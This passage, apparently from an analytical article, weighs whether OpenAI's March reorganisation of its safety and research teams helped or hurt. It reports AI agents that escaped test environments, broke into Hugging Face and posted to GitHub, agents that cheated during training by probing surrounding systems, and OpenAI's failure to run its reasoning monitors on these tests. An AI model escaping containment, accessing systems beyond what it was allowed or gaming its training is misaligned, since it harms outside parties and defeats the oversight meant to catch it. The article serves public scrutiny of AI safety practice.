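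Supporters of the March arrangement can point out that the people in charge of training did stop it. They held back OpenAI's largest planned run while the company was racing Anthropic and Google and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Will Anthropic slow down?*, Heath (2026) found it hard not to imagine a strong market reaction if a listed company had done the same. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called the pause a positive sign, and she had no obvious reason to flatter Altman, since she was on the board that fired him in 2023.

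The arrangement may also have made the pause easier to carry out, because Chen managed both the safety staff and the researchers who had to give up two weeks of training.

The best evidence for this view is Astra, since no outsider had forced OpenAI to disclose that model's test results. OpenAI announced its concerns within a day of reaching its conclusion, and it paused work while the result was still uncertain. In a smaller case, OpenAI said on 20 July that it had paused another unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

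But the executives had other reasons to pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort but argued that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI also had to repair the systems the agents had broken into before it could safely use them again. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, said keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause", according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*.

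### A failure under the same executives

Critics can reply that the pause was necessary only because containment had failed, and that it failed in both executives' areas. Chen's organisation developed the research model. OpenAI later found that in one of the training runs that produced the model, agents increasingly cheated by probing the systems around them, and that the training sometimes rewarded this. Brockman's organisation probably ran much of the infrastructure that the agents escaped from, and it had taken over the security team meant to protect that infrastructure.

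The lack of monitoring is especially damaging because OpenAI already had tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these tests. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that watching agents' logs closely was "101 of agent monitoring, especially at the frontier".

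This looks like the conflict of interest that the arrangement's critics would predict, because monitoring uses computing power that Chen's researchers wanted for training and Brockman had to supply. But there is no public evidence that anybody proposed monitoring these tests and was turned down because of the computing power it would use. OpenAI says it had concentrated on the uses of its models that it considered riskiest. That was a serious misjudgement, but a safety team under Altman could have made it too.

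### Why one incident cannot settle it

The break-in happened after the March change, but we can't know what would have happened without that change. While Altman oversaw the teams directly, they never had to contain a model this good at hacking. If he had kept both teams, Heidecke might have told him about the agents' messages in May, but only if someone had told Heidecke first. OpenAI has not said whether anyone did.

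Anthropic and Meta, which had not made OpenAI's change, both said after the attack that their own models had also hacked real systems during testing, though Anthropic's staff had given its models internet access by accident. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own hacking tests, and only two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that the models' growing abilities were a common cause, but it doesn't excuse OpenAI for missing the warnings.

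The pause is just as hard to attribute to the March change. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. So two companies that both kept much of their safety work close to research made opposite decisions that month. OpenAI's more serious incident may explain the difference better than its reporting lines do. If Altman had still overseen both teams, he would very probably have paused training after his company's models attacked another company.

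Heidecke still ran Safety Systems when the warnings came in May and June, but by the time of the pause, Glaese had taken over the safety teams and Heidecke was leaving. The people who missed the warnings may therefore not have been the ones who carried out the pause.

A record of smaller incidents would be more useful than this single large one. Outsiders could look for a change if OpenAI published how often its models broke test rules before and after March, how long each warning took to reach a senior manager, and how often somebody stopped a test. The company is still reviewing how it handled the early warnings, but it has not promised to publish such figures.
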